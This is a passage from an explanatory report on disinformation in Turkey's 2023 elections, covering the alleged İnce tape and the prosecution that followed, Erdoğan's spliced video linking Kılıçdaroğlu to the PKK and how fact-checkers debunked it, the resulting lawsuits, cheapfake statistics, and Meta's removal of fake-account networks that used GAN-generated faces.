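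The way Turkish authorities treated Yeşildağ's genuine videos offers a little circumstantial support. The day before the election, Twitter announced that it had restricted some accounts and content in Turkey. The court orders it published on 15 May covered accounts that had posted his corruption allegations, and Meta restricted 110 items containing them. But @ali_yesilda stayed online until election day, despite what DFRLab considered apparent violations of Twitter's rules on privacy and explicit content. The state could evidently get material restricted quickly. However, DFRLab did not report whether anyone had asked Twitter to remove the account, and Twitter could have removed it under its own rules.

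The government's motive is also uncertain. İnce's candidacy helped Erdoğan by dividing the opposition, so the AKP would ordinarily have left him alone. A more plausible aim would have been to discredit Yeşildağ, since a government supporter could have made his corruption allegations easier to dismiss by attaching his name to an unverified sex tape. The operator's promise to release tapes of AKP politicians as well might have been meant to disguise the operator's allegiance.

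That is speculation, and someone with no political employer could have behaved the same way. The account had already gone through several identities, and its operator may have chosen Yeşildağ in May 2023 because his videos were attracting attention. The promise of tapes from both camps would then have been a way to keep people watching.

### The criminal case

İnce made his complaint on 10 May, and the Ankara chief prosecutor opened an investigation the next day. The suspected offences included blackmail, threats and unlawfully obtaining and spreading personal data. On 11 May Turkey's state news agency also reported that the same office was investigating accounts for coordinated disinformation, after a complaint from Altun's Communications Directorate. Pro-government newspapers had accused the CHP of running "troll armies" throughout the previous week, without publishing a method or findings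 to support the claim. Because the prosecutor's office was acting on the directorate's complaint, it was not an obvious choice to investigate whether the government had released the tape.

Police began detaining suspects before the vote. Turkish Minute's *13 detained ahead of elections over defamation alleged by former presidential candidate* reported 17 warrants, with 13 people in custody and four abroad. The following week, Hürriyet Daily News's *17 suspects detained over fake İnce videotape* reported 17 people detained and four more wanted. Police may have found more suspects by then, or Hürriyet may have confused the number of warrants with the number of detentions.

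One detainee was the pollster Kemal Özkiraz, a critic of Erdoğan who had argued that İnce's candidacy was a lifeline for the president. Turkish Minute linked the detentions to social media posts about İnce that included pictures and purported phone conversations. Police may have been pursuing people who shared or discussed the material, as well as whoever first released it.

Eleven of the detainees went before a judge, who ordered three of them arrested, which in Turkish procedure means jailed before trial, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Three arrested over fake İnce videotape*. The three were a municipal worker and a tradesman, both from İzmir, and a businessman. The article repeated İnce's accusation against the Gülen movement but reported no connection between the movement and the three, and it did not explain what each of them had allegedly done.

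Prosecutors later drew up an indictment naming Güven and Oktay Yaşar, the owner of the Twitter account Ankara Kuşu ("Ankara Bird"). They accused Yaşar of destroying, hiding or altering evidence, aiding an armed terrorist organisation without belonging to it, insult, and obstructing a political candidate. The charges against Güven included leading an illegal organisation. Turkish Minute described both men as allegedly involved in spreading the footage. Its summary of the charges did not include forging the tape or operating @ali_yesilda.

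The Ankara 19th High Criminal Court rejected the indictment. The judges found too little evidence to try the two men together and no substantial evidence of Yaşar's alleged terrorist connection, and said the prosecutors had not clearly described the events behind the alleged crimes. The court asked the prosecutors for more information about the men's links to a terrorist organisation. The rejection was not an acquittal, and the court left open the possibility of separate trials.

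Turkish Minute writes sympathetically about the Gülen movement, which it calls "faith-based", and says the purge after the coup attempt was carried out under a pretext. Hürriyet Daily News uses the state's label, FETÖ, and presents the movement's responsibility for the coup attempt as fact. Despite their different political leanings, both papers reported the same investigation and the same suspected offences, so those details are fairly secure. The court's reasons come from Turkish Minute's summary of a report by DW Türkçe, the Turkish service of Germany's international broadcaster, so the finer points call for some caution.

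There seem to be no later reports of a revised indictment, a trial or a verdict. The prosecutors may have dropped the case, or it may have continued with little press coverage.

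## What was the video Erdoğan showed linking Kılıçdaroğlu to the PKK?

At a rally in Istanbul on 7 May 2023, a week before the vote, Erdoğan showed a short video that joined Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign advertisement to old footage of a commander of the PKK (Kurdistan Workers' Party), an armed group that Turkey, the EU and the US list as terrorist. The video is much easier to explain than the purported tape of İnce because the original recordings were already public and fact-checkers soon found them.

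### What the crowd saw

The AKP held the rally at Istanbul's disused Atatürk Airport. Erdoğan asked whether his patriotic citizens would vote for such people, pointed to a large screen and said, "Look, this is very important," according to Duvar English's *President Erdoğan displays montage video to link CHP and PKK in* (2023). Turkish Minute reported that he did not tell the crowd the video had been altered.

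According to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, the clip first showed a smiling Kılıçdaroğlu inviting voters to come to the ballot box together. It then cut to Murat Karayılan, a PKK founder, who also seemed to say "Come on" while the militants around him clapped along to Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song. Finally, a picture of Kılıçdaroğlu appeared over the militants.

The advertisement was called *Haydi*, which is Turkish for "come on." Because both men seemed to say the word and the song accompanied the militants, a viewer could easily take the two recordings for one film. On the day of the rally, at least one Twitter user claimed, in a tweet listed by CIMPLE Explorer, that the Nation Alliance had put Karayılan in one of its own campaign advertisements.

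### Finding the originals

Ünker and Sparrow (2023), journalists at the German broadcaster DW, traced both halves in *Fact check*. They compared the clip with the full advertisement on Kılıçdaroğlu's YouTube channel. His words, the movement of his right arm and the young people behind him matched a scene that begins 37 seconds in. Whoever edited the clip enlarged the picture, so it looked like a close-up. In the real advertisement, the next shot shows two women leaving a building.

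To find the other half, they searched for similar images of Karayılan in military dress and found a video on the website of Firat News Agency, a Kurdish outlet, with an article dated 15 August 2021. In the video, Karayılan talks about the start of the PKK's armed struggle, which began on 15 August 1984, so this was evidently an anniversary message.

The Turkish fact-checker Teyit published an analysis within hours of the rally. It found that someone had edited old footage of Karayılan into the advertisement, and Yılmaz notes that this was the only claim by Erdoğan that Teyit classed as a fabrication. The next day, Doğruluk Payı, another Turkish fact-checker, rejected the claim about the Nation Alliance's advertisement.

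Accounts differ on the age of the PKK footage. Reuters said it had appeared online ten months earlier, or about July 2022, while DFRLab dated it to about 2021. The 2021 date is better supported for the shot of Karayılan, because DW identified the article and its publication date. Reuters may have found a later copy. The editor may also have used two PKK recordings, since Reuters described militants cheering their jailed leader, Abdullah Öcalan, whereas DW described Karayılan talking about the armed struggle. Both dates are well before March 2023, when the Nation Alliance chose Kılıçdaroğlu as its candidate, so the militants could not have been clapping to his campaign song.

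### Why it was a cheapfake

Duvar English called the clip both a "montage" and a "deepfake" in the same article, and Turkish Minute also called it a deepfake. Ünker and Sparrow concluded that it did not appear to be one. The editor cut two recordings together, enlarged one, added a song and overlaid a picture, all of which ordinary editing software can do. Nobody has reported any sign that a program generated either man's face or voice.

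The CHP's recent warnings may explain the mistake, since journalists were probably expecting a deepfake. Duvar English called the clip one and immediately afterwards mentioned Kılıçdaroğlu's 2 May warning about online manipulation. Someone who looked for the usual traces of AI would have found nothing wrong with either man, because the deception was in the order of the shots and the soundtrack. A viewer needed the original advertisement to detect it.

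### Where the clip had been before

The clip was already public when Erdoğan showed it. According to Yılmaz, it first circulated on social media in early May, and some news websites then ran it under the headline "CHP-Qandil Collaboration". Qandil is the mountain range in northern Iraq where the PKK has its headquarters.

Nobody has publicly established who made the video. In October 2023 the journalist Altan Sancar wrote that an account called Büyük Türkiye ("Great Turkey") was the first to spread it, according to Turkish Minute (2023). Turkish Minute's summary of Meta's findings links the account to a network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had removed for using fake accounts. The summary does not mention the video, so the claim that the account spread it first depends on Sancar's report.

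Sancar had also reported, in July 2023 for the news site Diken, that the CHP's campaign team warned the party's management that the clip was spreading rapidly. The management ignored the warning, according to the summary in Duvar English's *CHP ignored warnings about montage video during election campaign*. If so, the party lost a chance to expose the clip before Erdoğan showed it to a far larger audience.

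### "Montage or not"

Erdoğan kept using the clip after fact-checkers had exposed it. On 11 May, the day İnce withdrew, he told students on television that the head of the terrorist group was behind Kılıçdaroğlu, and that each of them said "come on". Presidential officials declined to comment when Reuters asked about the doctored video. Kılıçdaroğlu called it a lie and said he was saddened that the president himself was using such language. Erdoğan also played the video at a later rally, and Yılmaz writes that it became well known as misleading only then.

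Erdoğan gave his best-known defence on 22 May, six days before the runoff, on the state broadcaster TRT. Abdülkadir Selvi, a columnist close to the government, said he had not understood who was supposed to have filmed videos with whom. Erdoğan answered that Kılıçdaroğlu had videos with those in Qandil and that, "manipulated or not", the recordings existed, as bianet's *Erdoğan acknowledges Kılıçdaroğlu-PKK video may be fabricated* (2023) translated it. Duvar English's *CHP files criminal complaint against Erdoğan over montage video linking Kılıçdaroğlu with* quoted him more bluntly as saying it "doesn't matter if it's a montage or not". The Turkish phrase in tweets reproduced by Turkish Minute, *ama montaj ama şu ama bu*, means roughly "whether it's a montage, or this, or that", so Duvar's translation is loose, although it conveys his indifference well enough.

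His answer combined two accusations. He first said that Kılıçdaroğlu had filmed videos with the PKK, but the rally video is not evidence of that, because the two men never appeared together in the original footage. He then said that PKK members had supported the opposition in videos, which they could have done without Kılıçdaroğlu's involvement or consent.

Kılıçdaroğlu treated the remark as a confession and called Erdoğan a *montajcı sahtekar*, which bianet translated as "manipulative charlatan". Nesrin Nas, a former leader of the Motherland Party, said it was painful to hear a president make excuses for a fake video. Altun, the communications director, objected to Kılıçdaroğlu's language and said the nation would hold anyone who insulted Erdoğan accountable.

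Erdoğan removed any doubt at a rally in Sivas the next day, when he called the video a product of "the quick wit of our young people", according to Duvar English's *Turkish man detained after filing criminal complaint against Erdoğan*. The word "our" suggests that his own supporters had made it. But the pro-government paper Daily Sabah, in *Erdoğan slams continued PKK support for Kılıçdaroğlu* (2023), quoted him as crediting the vaguer "a couple of witty youths", and neither version identifies anyone.

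Muharrem Erkek, a deputy chairman of the CHP, argued that the remark on TRT proved Erdoğan had known the video was a montage when he shared it. The remark doesn't prove what he knew on 7 May, when an aide could have handed him the clip without explaining it. But by 12 May several fact-checkers had exposed the video and Reuters had asked his office about it. It is hard to believe that he still didn't know it was a montage when he defended it ten days later.

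### The claim that the PKK backed Kılıçdaroğlu

The government mainly argued that the video's message was true even if someone had edited it. İbrahim Kalın, the president's spokesman, said the video's elements were real and the proper question was whether PKK members had made such statements. He said PKK leaders had endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu in other videos, and asked why the CHP had not objected to those.

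Daily Sabah admitted that the footage was "heavily edited" but supported this argument. It reported that the PKK had for months openly wanted Erdoğan gone and that several senior members had backed Kılıçdaroğlu, but it did not name them or cite particular statements. Their support is plausible, since the PKK had fought Erdoğan's government for years and only Kılıçdaroğlu had a realistic chance of defeating him.

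The pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP), then the third-largest party in parliament, had endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. It faced a possible ban over alleged links to the PKK, which it denied. Daily Sabah treated the HDP's support as further evidence of collusion, but that conclusion depends on the disputed links.

Even genuine endorsements would not prove that Kılıçdaroğlu worked with the PKK, because candidates do not choose who endorses them. Reuters noted that Erdoğan had repeatedly suggested links between the PKK and the opposition without providing evidence, and the CHP denied any collaboration. Erkek added that Kılıçdaroğlu was the only party leader the PKK had tried to assassinate.

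The rally video also fails Kalın's own test, because Karayılan spoke long before Kılıçdaroğlu became a candidate. Whatever other PKK members said in 2023, this footage did not show anyone endorsing Kılıçdaroğlu. If the government had real endorsements on video, it could have shown those instead.

### Complaints and lawsuits

On 23 May the CHP filed a criminal complaint against Erdoğan and whoever had made and spread the video, alleging slander, forgery, deliberately spreading misleading information and inciting hatred. The complaint had little chance of leading to a case against Erdoğan. Under the Turkish constitution, only parliament can open a criminal investigation of a sitting president, by a three-fifths vote, and his alliance had just kept its majority there. This protection did not cover the people who made the clip, but there seem to be no reports of charges against them.

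Oktay Avcu, a citizen in the southern province of Mersin, also filed a complaint, accusing Erdoğan of deceiving the public with fake montage videos. He submitted it after police stopped him from making a press statement outside the courthouse. The police then detained him on the prosecutor's orders. Duvar English, which cited the newspaper Cumhuriyet for the story, did not report what offence the prosecutor suspected or how long the police held him.

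Kılıçdaroğlu had more success with a narrower request. The Ankara 6th Penal Judgeship of Peace blocked access to a tweet containing the video because it attacked his personal rights, according to bianet's *Judge orders block on misleading video linking Kılıçdaroğlu to PKK*. The reported order covered only that tweet, and by then Erdoğan had been showing the video at rallies for more than two weeks.

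Three days before the runoff, Kılıçdaroğlu also sued Erdoğan for one million lira (then about $50,000). He promised to give the money to an education fund for the children of fallen soldiers, according to The New Arab's *Turkish opposition leader sues Erdogan ahead of runoff* (2023). No ruling in this suit appears to have been reported.

Kılıçdaroğlu did win an older case, which is easy to confuse with this one. Turkish Minute's *Former CHP leader wins defamation lawsuit against Erdoğan* reported that a court ordered Erdoğan to pay him five kuruş, a twentieth of a lira, the symbolic sum he had asked for. In a June 2022 speech, Erdoğan had accused him of defending terrorists and called him "the biggest thief". The case shows that a Turkish court was willing to rule against the president over similar accusations, but it is a poor guide to how a judge would treat the video because the speech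 contained so many insults.

### Cheapfakes in the wider campaign

Yılmaz reports that Teyit's staff encountered cheapfakes rather than deepfakes. The rally video was the most prominent of these, and another was a picture that placed Kılıçdaroğlu beside Öcalan. Teyit published 201 analyses of election claims between 1 January and 31 May 2023. Of these, 151 examined material on social media and in the press, and 50 examined statements by politicians.

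Among the 151 analyses, the most common label was "false connection", which Teyit applied 49 times to material such as a real photograph attached to an unrelated event. "Manipulation" was second, with 46 uses. An analysis could have more than one label. Teyit judged 140 of the claims false and sorted 108 of those by the political bloc they attacked or favoured. The Nation Alliance was the most frequent target, with 44 claims.

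Simple cuts could reverse a speaker's meaning. DFRLab found a paid advertisement on Meta's platforms in which Canan Kaftancıoğlu, the CHP's Istanbul chair, seemed to promise peace that would include those who make propaganda for a terrorist organisation. The advertisement cut the end of her sentence, which specified people who had done so "while ruling this country", a criticism of the government.

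Teyit's figures can't show how common deepfakes were across the whole campaign. Its staff chose claims that were spreading widely, seemed important or needed a quick answer, and only those they could check with public sources. They could not scan every platform, and some suspicious posts disappeared before anyone could study them. Yılmaz describes the result as a specific slice of the false information around the election.

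The finding that cheapfakes prevailed also has at least one exception, Kılıçdaroğlu's AI-voiced English speech, which Teyit itself exposed. The finding doesn't cover the purported tape of İnce either, since none of the eight analyses Yılmaz lists of claims about İnce and his party concerns the tape.

### The AI in Meta's takedown

Meta documented a different use of AI in its threat report of August 2023. It had removed two networks based in Turkey for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means that people worked together through fake accounts to mislead others about who they were. Turkish Minute gave these figures:

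| | Network linked to four social media agencies | Network linked to the news site Turkuaz Gazetesi |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 60 | 34 |
| Facebook pages | 37 | 49 |
| Facebook groups | None reported | 107 |
| Instagram accounts | 20 | 12 |
| Followers of the pages | About 1.3 million | About 1.9 million |
| Spending on advertisements | About $667,000 | About $21,000 |

The agencies behind the first network, including Büyük Türkiye, made profile photographs with generative adversarial networks. One program generates faces, another classifies images as real or generated, and the first is adjusted until the second can no longer reliably tell its faces from real photographs. Because the people pictured do not exist, a reverse image search finds no original.

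These portraits count as deepfakes, but they were used to make fake accounts look like real people, not to impersonate any politician. Making the rally video did not require this technology, even if Sancar is right that one of the network's accounts spread it first.

Meta's decision doesn't show whether he is right, because the company looks for deceptive behaviour by accounts and does not judge whether their posts are true. The networks would also have had little time to spread the clip on Facebook and Instagram, since it appeared in early May and Turkish Minute says Meta removed them before the elections. But the network's operators also used Twitter and TikTok, where Meta could not stop them.

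### How many people saw it, and did it change votes?

No published count shows how many people saw the rally video. Reuters put the crowd on 7 May at hundreds of thousands. Erdoğan claimed 1.7 million, which Teyit judged an exaggeration. Yılmaz says many more people saw the clip on social media and news channels, but gives no number.

The reach of Teyit's correction is known more precisely. By 27 July 2023, its Twitter post about the video had reached 337,783 users and its Facebook post 7,566. The Twitter figure is about one user for every 160 valid votes in the first round, and some of those users may not have been voters. Other outlets also exposed the clip, so more people must have learned it was fake, but the correction probably reached far fewer people than the video did.

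The video's effect on votes is unknown. DFRLab thought messages linking a candidate to terrorism were likely to resonate with Turkish voters because security was a major concern for them. Yılmaz also considered the subject important to voters but was unsure how much such material had swayed them.

Kılıçdaroğlu did worse in the vote than in Konda's poll, which finished its interviews on the day Erdoğan first showed the video. The video may not explain the difference, because the poll may have overestimated Kılıçdaroğlu's support from the start. Erdoğan and his allies had also made the same accusation in speeches throughout the campaign, so even a real loss of votes over terrorism would not show that the video caused it. Most people at an AKP rally presumably already intended to vote for Erdoğan.

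It is also unclear whether the video contributed to the violence in Erzurum on 7 May, when protesters stoned a rally held by the CHP's Ekrem İmamoğlu and injured dozens of people. Some shouted a slogan linking his supporters to Öcalan. DFRLab attributed the attack to the wider campaign of accusations, which is reasonable, but Erdoğan first showed the video that same day, and nobody has shown that the attackers had seen it. No one appears to have published a survey comparing how people planned to vote before and after watching the clip.
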